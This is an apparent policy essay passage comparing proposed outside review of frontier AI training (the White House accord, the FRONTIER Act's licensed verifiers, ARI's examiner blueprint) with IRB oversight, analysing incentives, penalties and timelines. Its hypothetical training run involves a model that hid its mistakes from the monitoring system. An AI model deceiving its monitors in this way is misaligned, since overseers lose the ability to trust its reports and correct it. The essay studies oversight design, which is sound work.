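In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to letting them in. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company could watch a training run as it happens and question the engineers, whereas an IRB mostly reads what the investigator wrote. But both pledges are voluntary, so the companies can decide whom to admit, what to show them and how long they stay. They can also drop the pledges, as Anthropic has already done with its earlier pledge to pause.

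On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to work with an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's directors receives the auditor's reports and must make sure any problems are fixed.

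Axios summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord sets no common test and provides for no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore pick its own auditor and continue a training run while its directors consider the auditor's findings.

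An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. An audit can embarrass a company or give prosecutors evidence, but a yearly audit is a poor way to stop a training run, because a three-month run has a 75% chance of starting and finishing between two audits.

A California bill, SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection is a reason to seek certification, but a developer willing to do without it could train and release a model anyway. Developers would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Another 2025 bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors register with the state. Registration would help people identify auditors, but it is weak evidence of competence, since GAO managed to register a review board that didn't exist.

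### The FRONTIER bill's licensed verifiers

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private reviewer licensed by the Department of Commerce. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, developed this model of review.

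The verifier would judge whether, with a developer's safeguards in place, the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Unlike an IRB, the verifier would therefore have to consider harm to the wider public.

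The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would also review models that only the developer's employees use. At least every six months, it would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so management could not delay or soften bad news. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough.

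The developer could keep working throughout. The bill doesn't itself require a developer to make the changes the verifier recommends, though Commerce could write rules that do. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would not have to act on the warning, but could suspend the model's development, release or internal use with an order that takes effect on delivery. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding.

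One clause comes closer to prior approval. It would bar developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file a statement about their ownership and pay a fee. This is only registration, because Commerce would not judge the model. But Congress could turn it into prior approval by also requiring a reviewer to approve training before it starts.

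The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action by 9 September beyond its referral to two committees in July. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers, which could block the Illinois audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep more protective state laws in force, but she had not released the full text ten days later.

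If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Government examiners and a court order

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government itself examine developers, arguing that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Federal teams would test models and inspect safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks.

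Private verifiers could join once the government certified that enough good ones existed. At first each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, to work alongside the government's examiners. Later the government would assign a second verifier and do a smaller share of the examinations itself. Verifiers would check only whether a developer was following its published safety framework, and the government would always decide whether the framework was good enough.

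Senior officials could order an emergency halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court considered the request. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI expects such emergencies to be rare because developers would have to write the conditions for stopping work into their own frameworks. It suggests, for example, that work should halt while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. This comes closest to the IRB's default, under which a study waits until the board is satisfied. But the suggestion is a single sentence in a blueprint, and its effect would depend heavily on how Congress wrote it into law.

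| | White House accord | FRONTIER verifier | ARI blueprint | Commercial IRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | The company, from licensed verifiers | The government examines first; later the company and the government each choose a verifier | Usually the sponsor |
| Who pays | Not specified | The company | Public money for examiners; company fees for verifiers, through a government-run fund | Usually the sponsor |
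| What the reviewer sees | What the company agrees to show | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Models and safety practices | Mostly the investigator's documents |
| Is training covered? | Yes, but it needs no approval | Yes, but it needs no approval | Yes, and a dispute over safeguards should halt it | The trial can't start without approval |
| After a negative finding | Directors must get the problem fixed | The company responds, and Commerce can suspend work in an emergency | Government penalties, or a halt that a court must extend | The trial doesn't start |

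A FRONTIER verifier would have better access than a commercial IRB. But it would be similarly dependent on the company it reviews, and it would not have the IRB's veto.

### The 1 March training run again

Suppose FRONTIER applies to the developer whose chief executive wants to start a three-month training run on 1 March. The verifier had previously found the company's safeguards adequate, but on 1 March it concludes that they no longer are, because the last model hid its mistakes from the monitoring system.

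The verifier has until 8 March to report this. The company has until 15 March to reply, and the verifier has until 22 March to give its opinion of the reply. The company must send that opinion to Commerce by 29 March. If everyone uses all the time allowed, nearly a third of the run will be over before this exchange ends, and the company will have broken no rule by continuing.

The Secretary could suspend the run sooner only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that hides its mistakes is worrying, but the Secretary might reasonably doubt that it poses an imminent risk of killing 50 people.

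If the Secretary suspended the run, the company would have good reason to obey. Defying an emergency order could cost it $10 million a day, or about $900 million over the whole run, whereas starting on time was worth $500 million to it in the earlier example. Anyone who wilfully defied the order could also face up to ten years in prison.

The penalty for refusing the verifier access is much weaker, at most $1 million a day for each violation, so one violation lasting the whole run would cost about $90 million. A company that expected a damaging report could refuse access, pay the fine and come out ahead, unless a judge ordered it to comply. Since the Secretary would rely on the verifier to learn about the danger, the bill should punish refusing access at least as heavily as defying an order.

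Under ARI's proposal, the dispute over monitoring should be enough to halt the run. If officials used the emergency power instead, an order issued on 1 March would lapse on 4 March unless they had gone to court by then.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It probably would not cover the run on 1 March. It might also not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

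### A reviewer with five clients

A reviewer with five clients that pay equal fees loses 20% of its revenue when one leaves. If its profit margin were 10% and it couldn't quickly cut its costs, it would start losing money.

Commercial IRBs usually have many more clients than an AI reviewer would. In the earlier example, a refusal that made one client 25 percentage points more likely to leave cost the board an average of 0.5% of its revenue. If an AI reviewer had five clients of equal size, the same reaction from one of them would cost it an average of 5%. On the same assumptions, refusing would make financial sense for the AI reviewer only if the chance of being caught approving something dangerous were above one in 20, compared with one in 200 for the commercial IRB.

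More competition among reviewers would make this worse. If three reviewers divided five equal developers as evenly as possible, losing one client would cost a reviewer at least half its revenue. But a developer that must hire a licensed verifier can't easily threaten to leave if there are only one or two to choose from.

FRONTIER offers some protection against a verifier that is too eager to please. Commerce could license a verifier only after finding it independent of the AI industry, and GAO would report each year on whether verifiers remained independent. Commerce would also revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. It might be too strong, since a verifier could protect its licence by listing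 every conceivable fault, and the developer would then have trouble telling which ones mattered.

The bill also gives verifiers one less reason to be careful, because it protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Supporters can argue that nobody would do the work if a single disaster could bankrupt them. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners were doing the same checks, but would remove it once the public depended on the verifier. ARI's rule seems better, because a careless private reviewer is most dangerous when nobody else is checking.

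### Four ways to reduce the dependence

Having a regulator assign the reviewer would help most. In the earlier example of board shopping, a sponsor free to choose the one lenient board among five had a 60% chance of getting a flawed protocol approved. If a regulator picked one of the five at random, the chance would fall to 20%.

ARI's last phase, in which the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns the other, could do better still. Suppose the developer picks the lenient verifier, the government assigns a strict one that approves only 10% of flawed projects, and either can stop the work by objecting. If they judge independently, a flawed project gets past both only 6% of the time. But two verifiers also stop more sound projects. If each wrongly objects to 10% of them, at least one will object to 19%.

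An assigned verifier still depends on the regulator for work. A government that wanted quick releases could keep assigning lenient verifiers. Choosing among qualified verifiers by lot would make this harder.

Pooling fees in a government-run fund does little if developers still choose their verifiers. The fund pays whichever verifier a developer picks, so the verifier still loses 20% of its revenue when that client leaves. Pooling works when the regulator also assigns the verifiers, because no developer can then reward or punish one by moving its business.

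ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. A verifier paid equally by five developers, with no other income, gets 20% of its revenue from each, so a 10% cap would force it to find other income. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which makes compliance possible but may leave verifiers heavily dependent on individual developers.

Fixed terms mostly postpone the problem. If a developer can't dismiss its verifier for three years, a verifier that objects in the first year is safe for two more, but one whose contract is about to end again has a reason to please the developer. A term that can't be renewed removes this reason, since the verifier will lose the client whatever it does. ARI's compulsory rotation would have a similar effect, though with so few developers a verifier could expect to work for the same one again. Each new verifier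 would also have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. FRONTIER sets no minimum term, but Commerce could add one by regulation.

FRONTIER does better on disclosing earlier refusals. The verifier sends its report to Commerce as well as to the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so a developer could not hide a bad report by changing verifiers. An IRB usually has no such record of what another board decided. A developer might still dismiss a verifier shortly before a report was due. Requiring every departing verifier to file a final report, including the reasons for leaving, would largely solve this problem.

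### How AI differs from biomedical research

Outside review of AI has a large advantage over the IRB system because there are few developers to watch. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of FRONTIER, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on only a handful of companies. FDA conducts an average of 133 board inspections a year. The same number divided among five AI developers would allow an inspection of each about every two weeks.

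The largest training runs are also hard to hide. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips. Chip suppliers and electricity companies would know about a project of that size, even if they didn't know what it was for. By contrast, a virologist can alter a virus with equipment that many laboratories own.

This advantage may shrink. ARI notes that better methods may let developers match today's leading models with less computing power. It proposes that the regulator adjust the threshold as that happens. FRONTIER would let Commerce raise its threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could eventually fall below it.

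Enforcement is harder because the leading AI developers, unlike Johns Hopkins, do not depend on federal research grants. The FDA's control over drug sales is a closer parallel, but neither FRONTIER nor ARI's blueprint would require a general licence to sell an AI model. The government would have to rely on fines, emergency orders and courts.

Training is also more continuous than a drug trial, which can't begin until the first patient enrols. A developer may keep training a model after releasing it, or use one model to help build the next. FRONTIER counts later rounds of training towards its threshold and requires Commerce to define which changes to a model are substantial. A three-month run would still have an even chance of starting and finishing between two six-monthly reports. The verifier would have to report within a week of concluding that a change had invalidated its earlier findings,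 but it would notice the change only if it was watching between reports.

Qualified reviewers are scarce too. ARI thinks the government could keep enough deep expertise, but probably couldn't continuously examine every developer and type of risk. The shortage could also delay private review indefinitely, because under FRONTIER, developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after Commerce had licensed one with room for new clients.

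Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check the reviewers. FRONTIER would let a developer forbid its annual auditor to copy documents or take notes. Developers could impose only narrower restrictions on the licensed verifier, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limits on its access. The public would see redacted reports and could not use freedom of information law to get the full versions from Commerce. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But Edward Hammond checked biosafety committees by comparing their minutes with public grant records, and an outsider could not easily do the same for AI.

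### Delay, licences and self-policing

Prior approval would delay useful work as well as dangerous work. An AI board might take 44 days to review each release, the average time for a university IRB review. If the developer kept working on its next model during the review, each model would reach users 44 days late, but the delays would not add up. If the developer had to stop training during each review, four reviews a year would halt training for 176 days, or nearly half the year. A board could avoid most of this loss by reviewing the plan for each run while the previous run was still going.

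FRONTIER's sponsors chose speed over a stricter check. FRONTIER does not require approval, so it avoids nearly all delay but would probably not have stopped the run on 1 March.

Separate state laws could also slow developers down. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one consistent national standard, while Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. If several states each demanded their own audit, developers would face the kind of duplication that the single-IRB requirement was meant to end. But a mistake in a single audit for every state would affect all of them, just as a single IRB's mistake affects every study site.

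Another objection is that private reviewers are a distraction. If only the government can enforce a refusal, it may seem simpler for the government to license large training runs itself. A government examiner has no clients to lose, and courts and Congress can hold it accountable.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers because they can adapt as models change, which detailed standards written into law can't easily do. A licensing office could also adapt if Congress gave it broad discretion, but then everyone would have to trust its officials. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Under FRONTIER, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, so they would have to give written reasons and defend a final order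 in court.

Biology already combines the two kinds of control, since a few of the most dangerous experiments need a federal official's approval as well as an IBC's. In AI, private verifiers could similarly check routine changes while the government approved a small number of the riskiest runs. That would use scarce federal examiners where mistakes would do the most harm, though someone would have to decide in advance which runs were risky.

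The companies that signed the White House accord believe each is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said their controls and audits should give people more confidence. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 although no reviewer could legally force it to. The companies also know their models best, and a disaster would hurt them too.

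But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a disaster could cost other people much more. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. If the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is at most $100 million, so the release still looks profitable to its shareholders. Its managers might hold the model back anyway, out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation, but the public would be relying on them to act against their financial interest. The signatories of the White House AI accord left room for regulation, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).
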